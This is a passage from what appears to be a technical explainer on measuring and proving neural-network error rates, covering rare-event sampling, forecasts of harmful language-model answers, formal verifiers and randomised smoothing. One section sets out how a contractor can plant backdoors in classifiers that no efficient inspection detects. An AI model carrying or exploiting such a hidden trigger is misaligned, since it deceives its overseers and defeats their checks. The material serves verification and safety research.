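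Importance sampling also works on a language model's answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples answers from the altered model, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers.

### Moving towards failure in stages

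Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a method that doesn't require knowing where the errors are. It needs only a score that measures how close each input comes to failure and reaches 0 when the network fails. In the toy network, the stop score does this. The method, adaptive multi-level splitting, breaks one rare event into several fairly common ones:

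1. Draw N inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the highest-scoring tenth of the inputs reach, or 0 if that is lower.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

The estimated error rate is the product of the shares kept in each round. For example, if the level reaches 0 after five rounds that each kept a tenth and a final round that kept half, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.5, or one in 200,000. If the network never errs, the level never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop once the product falls below a chosen threshold and report an estimate of zero.

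They tried this on a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 specifications for it, and formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found a violating input for each of the 172 and returned zero for the other 328, usually in about three seconds per specification. Plain random sampling took about three minutes and ten billion inputs per specification, and missed the eight rarest errors. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on an image classifier with about two million weights, wherever the errors were common enough to compare.

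The toy network is much harder for splitting. With 1,000 starting pigeons, the first level is about −0.55, and only 0.03 per cent of pigeons lie in the corner and score that high. There is a 74 per cent chance that the starting 1,000 include no such pigeon. If so, the survivors gather around (1, 0.5), where the gradient search also got stuck, and with short steps they never cross to the corner. The running product shrinks until the method stops and returns zero. With 10,000 starting pigeons the chance of this falls to 5 per cent, but that is almost as many pigeons as plain sampling needs. Splitting saves effort when scores rise gradually towards an error, which they don't do here.

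Webb and colleagues note that a nonzero estimate proves the network can fail, because it comes with inputs that make it fail, but an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that it cannot.

### Estimates that rest on an argument

Every method described so far gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one witness. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, as an example where this is a problem. Finding an input that produces one particular output is computationally infeasible, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate. If the bits behave like fair coin tosses, it is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Any search for witnesses would likewise fail on a network that misbehaved only when a scrambled version of its input matched a secret value.

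The estimate for SHA-256 is an example of what Christiano and colleagues call a heuristic argument. It rests on the presumption of independence. If you know the average of X and the average of Y but nothing about how the two are related, you estimate

average of XY ≈ (average of X) × (average of Y)

and revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so there should be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. If x is prime, then x + 2 is odd and so more likely to be prime, while other connections work in the opposite direction. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the argument gives a good reason to expect it.

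The same argument fails badly for primes that differ by 1. It predicts just as many pairs until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues use this case to show that a probability of this kind accounts for bad luck but not for the chance that someone will find an overlooked connection.

Suppose that 1 per cent of photographed pigeons have a redness above 0.99 and 1 per cent have a featheriness above 0.99. An engineer who assumes the two are independent estimates that one pigeon in 10,000 has both. If those pigeons are spread evenly over that range, the toy network misreads about 85 per cent of them. But close-ups at sunset raise both values, so the share with both could be as high as one in 100, and the engineer has to raise the estimate accordingly.

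This kind of reasoning lies somewhere between proof and interpretability. A proof verifier can't assess a claim until it receives a complete proof. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that always outputs a best guess from the arguments it has received so far. Like interpretability, it would draw on how the network works inside, but an argument could be useful without covering everything. They list six properties a good estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they know of no estimator with all six. The general method is therefore still an open problem, although particular estimates can be made by hand.

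Wu and Hilton tested a simple version of the idea against importance sampling. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each kind of text, they estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

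Both importance-sampling methods favour input text that raises the target token's score. One chooses each input token separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole texts and can account for combinations of tokens. The heuristic method, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the list of numbers that the model computes just before its output for each sample and splits it into two parts. These parts are uncorrelated across the samples, and the method assumes that they are independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. A simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

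Both importance-sampling methods beat the heuristic one, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did hardly better than always giving the same answer. The random walk worked best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Wu and Hilton graded an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate 100 times too low costs about 94, and one 100 times too high costs about 3.6, so the ranking favours methods that avoid false reassurance.

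The result counts against heuristic estimates, but only in a setting where searching for bad inputs works fairly well. Wu and Hilton are still interested in these estimates because training a network to lower one, without having to find a bad input, would be a new way to make the network safer. Lowering the estimate from importance sampling amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which engineers already do.

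In later work, Parulekar and Liu search for rare events among a trained model's internal numbers rather than in its text, partly because text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed in small steps. They also describe work by Wu and colleagues that comes with guarantees, but only for networks with random weights and inputs that follow a known formula. The guarantees therefore don't cover a road-sign recogniser, which has trained weights and inputs that follow no known formula.

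### Forecasts from near misses

An evaluation without failures can still be informative if some inputs came closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use these differences to predict what a language model would do in wide use. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each question has a probability p of producing a given harmful answer. The researchers converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of how rare each score was. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

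Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that are now several generations old. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the riskiest question among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across their tests of the riskiest question, the method gave too low a figure 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They extrapolated by no more than a factor of 1,000 and drew the small and large sets of questions from the same source.

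The forecast fails when wide use brings a kind of input that the evaluation lacked. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They argue that no forecasting method can get this right if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, and they propose retraining the model so that the common scores are informative about the rare ones. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this retraining cut the forecast's average squared error about 60-fold.

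Extrapolating from the highest scores fails on the toy network. If 1,000 random pigeons all fall outside the corner, a line through their ten highest scores typically predicts the first error after about 20,000 pigeons. The same pigeons would give the same line if the network had no third neuron. Both predictions are wrong, because the real network errs about once in 4,700 pigeons and the network without the neuron never errs.

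### A lower limit on harm

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix one prompt and look for a number that is provably no higher than the probability p of a harmful answer. A language model generates one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers therefore form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it.

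A checker labels each partial answer as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues require that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, so once the search reaches one, the path's whole probability counts towards p. Different harmful paths don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

(sum of the probabilities of the harmful paths found) ≤ p

Nazeri and colleagues find such paths quickly by using a direction in the model's internal numbers. They compute it by running 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers through the model, averaging the internal numbers for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. The search ranks every partial answer by its probability and by how closely the model's internal numbers align with the harmful direction. It extends the highest-ranked one with its most likely next tokens, and repeats.

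Here interpretability contributes to a proof without having to be right. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the lower limit is weaker, but the limit is still true. Similarly, one can use a heat map to suggest a witness and then run the network to check it.

With only 1,000 tokens per prompt, plain sampling never produced a harmful answer. The table compares the two methods' results with the model's randomness setting at 1.0 and the ten most likely tokens considered at each step.

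| Prompt and model | Proved lower limit from the search | Upper limit from plain sampling (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, Phi-4 | 2 in 100 trillion | 26% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Llama 3.2 3B | 8 in 10 billion | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank, Llama 3.2 3B | 2 in 100 million | 10.2% |

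The gap between the two columns is very large. The upper limits are so high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete answers. The formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, a stricter relative of the rule of three, implies about 12 error-free answers for a limit of 26 per cent and about 69 for a limit of 5.2 per cent.

The search can't supply a useful upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer because it would have to account for the answers it hasn't found. Subtracting the total probability of the complete answers that the checker passed as harmless from 1 would give a sound limit, but it would usually stay close to 1 because most of the probability is unexamined. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, the tree has about 10⁶⁴⁰ paths. The search visits hardly any of them and is designed to avoid the harmless ones.

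If cameras record redness and featheriness to three decimal places, there are 501,501 possible pigeons, and the toy network misreads 120 of them. If all pigeons are equally likely, finding ten of these errors proves that the error rate is at least ten in 501,501. But proving that the rate is no higher would require checking the other 501,491 pigeons.

The lower limit is also only as meaningful as the checker. In three of the four experiments, the checker was a list of three words or phrases, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful. One answer counted as harmful only says what the explosive is made of. So the proof concerns the probability of certain words, and a person still has to decide whether the answers are dangerous. This is not a serious problem for debugging, because the method returns the answers themselves. In one experiment it traced them to a strange, improbable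 opening token, after which the model named the ingredients.

### Whether a very small probability is enough

Many engineers would accept a low error rate without a proof that the error never happens. Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training a perfect one is almost certainly infeasible, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Requiring safety even in the worst case can also make a machine useless. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that avoids all risk and so finds no path through the rubble.

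They are just as critical of averages, which hide rare disasters, and recommend measuring how bad the worst few outcomes are. The toy network's average score over all pigeons is a safe −1.1, but its average over the worst 0.021 per cent is 0.97, well within the range for "stop sign".

The acceptable error rate depends on how often the network runs. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models answer billions of queries a day, so even an error rate of one in a billion would mean several errors a day. That many errors may be tolerable if they are rude replies, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

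The rate also applies only to the conditions in which engineers measured it, although a low rate gives some protection when conditions change. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, the error rate can rise at most c-fold. For the toy network, a change that makes some pigeons up to 100 times as common can raise the rate from 0.02 per cent to at most 2.1 per cent. But a faulty camera that pushed every pigeon into the small corner square would make those pigeons 1,250 times as common, and the limit would be no lower than the 26 per cent already calculated for that square.

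For deceptive models, Wu and Hilton suggest handling such shifts by measuring the error rate over a range of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in use. The error rate must then be far lower. If a situation has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the wide range, only an error rate below 10⁻²⁰ can rule out that the model always fails in it. Plain sampling cannot establish a rate that low, so a way to estimate it without finding an input that causes the error would be very valuable.

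Adversaries are a harder problem because they choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be the wrong one against an effective adversary, since it then matters whether the adversary can reach a bad input, not how rare such inputs are. In one experiment, they considered all the pictures whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a handwritten digit, and treated an error rate below e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as negligible. With 256 grey levels, there are at least 10¹¹⁰⁹ such pictures, so a network could pass this test and still misread 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

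Rarity slows down an attacker who can only guess. Someone showing random pigeons to the toy network would need about 4,700 attempts on average before it misclassified one as a stop sign. An attacker who has the weights can work out from the third neuron that the pigeon at (1, 1) causes the error, and can use it to trigger the error every time.

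## Exhaustive proof: how verifiers work and how far they reach

Formal verification covers every input in the domain, whereas random testing covers only a sample. For small networks, a verifier often returns a proof or a counterexample within minutes.

The current line of verifiers goes back to Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017 and tested on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The leading tool today is α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. It won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

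### From a claim to a proof or a witness

A verifier searches for an error in such a way that a completed search without a find amounts to a proof. Most tools follow roughly these steps:

1. Write down everything that would have to be true of an error. The input lies in the domain, every neuron computes what its weights dictate, and the output is the forbidden one.
2. Work through the layers and compute, for every neuron, a range that contains all the values it can take on the domain. If the resulting upper bound on the stop score is 0 or less, the claim is proved.
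3. Otherwise, run the network on promising inputs. If one of them produces the forbidden output, it is a witness and the claim is false.
4. If neither works, pick a neuron that could be on or off, treat the two possibilities as separate cases, and return to step 2 for each.

The search ends when it finds a witness or when every case has a bound of 0 or less. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off combinations. Within each one, the network computes a weighted sum, and a computer can find its highest value exactly. The procedure therefore always finishes in principle, but it may take far too long.

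Step 1 needs a way to express a ReLU without the "max". Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Its output h equals ReLU(z) exactly when some d, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

These conditions force h to equal z when d is 1, and to be 0 when d is 0. So d indicates whether the neuron is on, and everything else is linear. General-purpose optimisation software can solve problems in this form, and α,β-CROWN uses such software for smaller networks.

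The simplest way to do step 2 is interval arithmetic. It finds an upper bound on a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by the highest value of its input and each negative weight by the lowest, then adding up the products and the bias.

### The toy network, refuted and repaired

For the toy network the domain is all pigeons, so redness runs from 0 to 1 and featheriness from 0.5 to 1. The third neuron's weighted sum, x1 + x2 − 1.98, then lies between −1.48 and 0.02, and its output between 0 and 0.02. The interval bound on the stop score is

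1 − 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 + 200 × 0.02 = 3.9

This is above 0, so it doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't show an error either, because no pigeon scores 3.9. The calculation uses two different values for the same pigeon's featheriness, 0.5 in one place and 1 in another. So the verifier moves to step 3. A search that tries the corners of the domain finds the pigeon at (1, 1), where s = 2.9, which refutes the claim.

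Now suppose engineers lower the third neuron's weight from 200 to 50. The interval bound falls to 0.9, which still proves nothing, and this time no search will find a witness. The verifier has to split on the third neuron:

- If the neuron is off, the score is x1 − 2·x2 − 0.1, which is highest at (1, 0.5), where it is −0.1.
- If the neuron is on, the score is 51·x1 + 48·x2 − 99.1, which is highest at (1, 1), where it is also −0.1.

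No pigeon escapes both cases, so the repaired network never misreads one. The verifier has checked infinitely many inputs with two small sums.

Tighter bounds can save some of the splitting. α,β-CROWN encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network, so that it remembers how a neuron's output depends on the inputs. For the third neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of its range, which gives

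ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98) ≤ (x1 + x2 − 0.5)/75

Substituting this into the score with a weight of 50 lowers the bound from 0.9 to about 0.57, which is still too high to prove the claim. Interval arithmetic alone can prove the toy network correct for weights up to 5, and the straight lines can do so for weights up to 7.5. With a split on the neuron, the verifier can prove the claim for every weight up to 55, which covers all the weights for which it is true. In real networks, α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to get the tightest bound it can (the α in its name) and builds the conditions of each case into the bounds (the β).

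A verifier can split the input domain instead of the neurons. If it divides the set of pigeons at featheriness 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875, interval arithmetic proves the repaired network correct on each of the five strips. This works well when a network has a handful of inputs, but a photograph has far too many.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

The competition gives each tool a network, a claim and a time limit. The 2026 edition had 3,373 problems in its main track, and no set of related problems could take longer than six hours in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In 2025, it solved 2,575 problems in a smaller main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The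 two totals don't measure progress because the problem sets differed.

The overall share hides large differences between kinds of problem. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 on some of them.

| Task | Parameters | What may vary | Time limit per problem | Proved / refuted / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Five flight measurements, over part of their range | 116 seconds | 139 / 47 / 0 |
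| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Two to six measurements, over their whole range | About 90 seconds | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 colour values | 20 minutes on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Every pixel, slightly | 100 seconds | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Every pixel, slightly | 100 seconds | 127 / 33 / 40 |
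| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 480 seconds | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every colour value, by up to 1/255 of its range | 100 seconds | 123 / 0 / 77 |

Reluplex was first tried on the aircraft networks, where some of the original proofs took days or never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems on these networks with a limit of under two minutes per problem. Case splitting accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes straight-line bounds but never splits cases, proved only 54 of the 139 true claims about the same networks.

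A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem about a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of those about transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons could be either on or off for inputs in the region being checked, and on what other operations the network contains.

The traffic-sign networks are the closest example here to the car that must not brake for pigeons, and no tool proved any claim about them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims, so those 36 were false and no verifier could have proved them. The networks are also unusual, because most of their weights can only be +1 or −1, and the problems cover only nine photographs.

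None of these percentages estimates how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary network. People who propose problems tend to remove the easy ones, which are no use in a competition. The networks may also be unusually easy to verify, because engineers can train for that. One group of problems came from networks trained to keep their bounds tight. One of these networks labelled 83.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in any colour value would alter the correct answer. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of these pictures correctly, so the networks trained for verification are considerably less accurate.

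### Proofs about small neighbourhoods

Most of the image problems ask about local robustness. Take one photograph x′ that the network labels correctly. The claim is that the label stays the same for every x with

|xj − x′j| ≤ ε, for every input number j

For a photograph of a pigeon, this means that no combination of tiny changes to the pixels can turn the answer into "stop sign". The proposers of the controller problems say in Ladner et al. that most of the field's benchmarks cover either small changes to data samples or part of the input space.

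Local robustness is a proper correctness claim, but it covers only small changes to a particular input. Proving it for a picture of a pigeon rules out errors that sampling would probably never find, including those an attacker could cause by adding faint noise to the picture. The proof doesn't cover a picture of another pigeon taken from a different angle.

Many such proofs may still miss an error. Suppose a verifier checks the original toy network, with its weight of 200, on the neighbourhoods of 100 random pigeons, using an ε of 0.01. Only about one pigeon in 1,000 lies close enough to the bad corner for its neighbourhood to contain an error, so the engineer has a 91 per cent chance of getting 100 valid proofs of robustness for a network that still gets the pigeon at (1, 1) wrong.

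The engineer could instead cover the whole domain with neighbourhoods. Each is a square with sides of 0.02, so 1,250 would cover all pigeons, and the proof would fail at the corner, as it should. For MNIST pictures, which have 784 pixels, the same plan would take 50⁷⁸⁴ neighbourhoods, a number with more than 1,300 digits. Most of the pictures in them would be meaningless static, and the engineer would need another way to define which pictures count as "pigeons".

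### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than the networks discussed so far because their attention layers multiply together values computed from the input and pass the results through softmax. Transformers are therefore not piecewise linear, so fixing which neurons are on does not reduce them to a weighted sum. Verifiers can still bound these operations above and below with straight lines, and can split a value's range into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose.

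The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they label only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Their designers also replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No known counterexample contradicts it, but the designers had removed nearly all the pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose an unsound verifier. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems, so its 200 reported proofs need checking.

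Language is also harder to verify because a small change to a sentence doesn't correspond to a small change in a number. For this reason, one set of 1,080 problems covers only the last stage of a system, a classifier with 128 hidden neurons. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier uses them to decide, for example, whether somebody is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists of numbers as the domain. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the claims and refuted the other 662.

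The proofs cover every point in the box, but nobody has proved that the language model will place the next rewording inside it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Proofs and counterexamples are both useful for debugging the classifier, but they don't amount to a guarantee about a chatbot, whose network has billions of parameters.

### Certificates from random noise

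Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks, because it only has to run the network and never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put it in its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They replace the network with a smoothed version, which adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture, and returns the commonest answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then the smoothed version gives the same answer for every picture within a distance of

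R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can't change much.

The formula is a theorem, but p is estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, they establish only that p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which limits R to about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test pictures for a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical input, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step.

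This kind of certificate applies to the smoothed version of the network. Suppose the engineers smooth the original toy network with σ = 0.1 and clip the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1. At (1, 1), only 31 per cent of the noisy copies land in the error region, so the vote goes against "stop sign" and the smoothed version classifies the pigeon correctly, with a certificate for a distance of about 0.05. The original network still misclassifies that pigeon. The certificate is useful only if the car runs the smoothed version, which means running the network many times for every picture.

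Other researchers prove statements about probabilities without sampling. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, verify requirements that must hold for every probability distribution in a given set, such as all possible kinds of bounded sensor noise. They compute an upper bound on the worst violation, and if it is 0 or less, the requirement is met. For a network with randomly varying weights that reads MNIST digits, their method raised the provably robust accuracy from 60.2 to 74.6 per cent. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, bounds the average of the worst few outcomes over all distributions with a given mean and covariance. This suits an engineer who would accept a small risk but doesn't know exactly how inputs will be distributed. The engineer still has to estimate the mean and covariance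 from data and solve an optimisation problem that grows with the number of neurons.

### Bugs in the verifier and rounding in the car

A verifier is a program, and it can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample, but a report that a claim is proved has to be taken on trust if it comes without the proof. The competition therefore tests whether verifiers report false proofs. In one set of 60 problems, the designers hid counterexamples that the usual searches have trouble finding, to see which tools would report a proof anyway. The organisers penalised eight answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN.

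Across the main track, the organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. They recorded neither from Vibecheck, which came second overall. A Stony Brook University team built it in two months with an AI programming assistant. That is encouraging, but the organisers can detect a false proof only when somebody finds a counterexample. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the verifiers themselves.

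Rounding is harder to deal with because it affects what "correct" means. Suppose the engineers lower the toy network's weight only to 55. In exact arithmetic, the score at (1, 1) is 0, no pigeon scores higher, and the claim is true. But a computer can't store 1.98 or 0.1 exactly. Working from left to right with 64-bit numbers, it gets a score of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is above 0, so it outputs "stop sign". With 32-bit numbers, it gets about −10⁻⁶, so it doesn't output "stop sign". With a weight of 50, the margin of 0.1 is far larger than any rounding error in such a short formula, so the proof holds for both number formats.

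Kaulen and colleagues describe the same problem in the 2025 competition, where counterexamples violated a claim on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting any counterexample within a tolerance of one millionth. Under the looser rule, the number of answers they counted as incorrect or unsupported rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

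A tolerance can also make the scoring contradictory, because one tool may prove a claim while another finds an input that breaks it only when the tolerance is applied. In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that met the conditions exactly counted against other tools' proofs. One whose outputs met them only to within 0.0001 earned points for the tool that found it, but did not count against those proofs. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and accept that borderline cases will still depend on the details of the machine.

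Szász and colleagues point out that more exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not close the gap unless the deployed network also uses full precision. A sensible response is to prove the claim with a margin, and to prove separately that rounding errors on the target machine can't exceed that margin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding problem for certificates based on how steeply a network's scores can change.

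### Why some networks defeat every verifier

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete. NP-complete problems, which include many in scheduling and logic, have no known algorithm that is always fast. If one of them has such an algorithm, they all do, and most computer scientists believe none does.

The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the condition "a or b or not c", each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If each condition in a list has its own neuron, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make the sum 0, but the specification can exclude them by requiring ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) to be 0 for each input a, because this expression is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A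 fast way to decide whether any allowed input makes the sum 0 would therefore be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this type.

The theorem is about the worst case over all networks, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The competition includes 100 of these logic puzzles written as networks, with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. The aircraft networks each have 300 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verifiers finish because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small enough region of inputs, and because one good bound can rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

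How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how it is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose state is uncertain. In the toy network, for example, x1 could be written as 0.5 + ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x1), which changes no score but adds two neurons that a verifier may have to split on. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of the competition's Relusplitter problems, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94. Training can make verification easier by producing networks with few uncertain neurons.

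A single input is always enough to refute a false claim about a network, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, some true claims have no short proof. When a verifier runs out of time, the engineer can't tell whether the network has an error that is hard to find or is correct but takes too long to prove correct.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so the networks that are hard to verify may never come up in practice. A result from cryptography makes this less safe to assume when the person who trained the network may be dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that hands the training to an outside contractor. The contractor returns a network that performs well but contains a backdoor. With a secret key, the contractor can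 slightly alter any input to change the network's answer.

They prove two theorems, and the assumptions matter:

- If unforgeable digital signatures exist, a contractor can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This covers inspectors who can only run the classifier.
- For certain networks whose first layer consists of random weights, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. This rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, one of which underlies some modern encryption, have no efficient solution.

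"Efficient" covers any method whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. That includes every method engineers could practically run on a large network, such as heat maps, circuit analysis and random tests. For the networks in the second theorem, no such method can detect a backdoor noticeably better than guessing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a network by understanding its parts.

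The theorem also implies that no fast, sound verifier can prove that honestly trained networks of this type are robust to slight changes in their inputs. A sound verifier could never prove this of a backdoored network, because it would be false. If a fast one could prove it of the honest networks, running it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

The second theorem covers a special way of training, and nobody has proved or ruled out the same result for the methods behind today's large models. It concerns deliberate sabotage, so it gives no estimate of how often honest training hides an error by accident, and a clumsier backdoor may well be detectable. The company could check how the contractor trained the network instead of inspecting the result, or it could run a smoothed version of the network, which may neutralise a backdoor the company can't find. A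 correct proof for a particular network still holds, whoever trained it, because a backdoor that causes the forbidden error anywhere in the domain would be a counterexample to the claim.

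## Proofs built from an understanding of the network

A general-purpose verifier such as α,β-CROWN takes a network's weights and a specification, and runs the same search whether or not anyone knows how the network works. Gross and colleagues asked whether that knowledge could shorten a proof. If it can, explaining a network can be part of proving it correct, and there is a reply to the three-line argument against explanation as proof. Even if an explanation covers only part of a network, a proof can rely on it for that part and assume the worst about the rest.

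In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro applied a similar idea to AI safety, proposing to build powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements written by people. They argued that no other path guarantees control over such systems, and expected advanced AI to make the approach feasible by helping to interpret networks and prove things about them. Tegmark also worked on the binary adder, where the proof covered only the program extracted from the network. Gross and colleagues aimed to prove something about the network itself.

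### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no layer of ReLU neurons, and 8,320 weights. The researchers worked out how one network operates, then confirmed with measurements that all 151 operate the same way.

The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers, and each number's share depends almost entirely on its size. If one number is larger than another by 1, it gets about 3.4 times as much attention. In a list with a 60, a 59 and two much smaller numbers, the 60 gets about 77 per cent and the 59 about 23 per cent. A list with a 60 and three 59s is harder, because the 60 gets only 53 per cent.

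The head then copies what it attends to. Each number in the list adds to the scores of all 64 possible answers, in proportion to the attention it receives. It usually adds most to its own score, about 22 points more than it adds to the average other answer, so the largest number normally ends up with the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01 per cent of lists.

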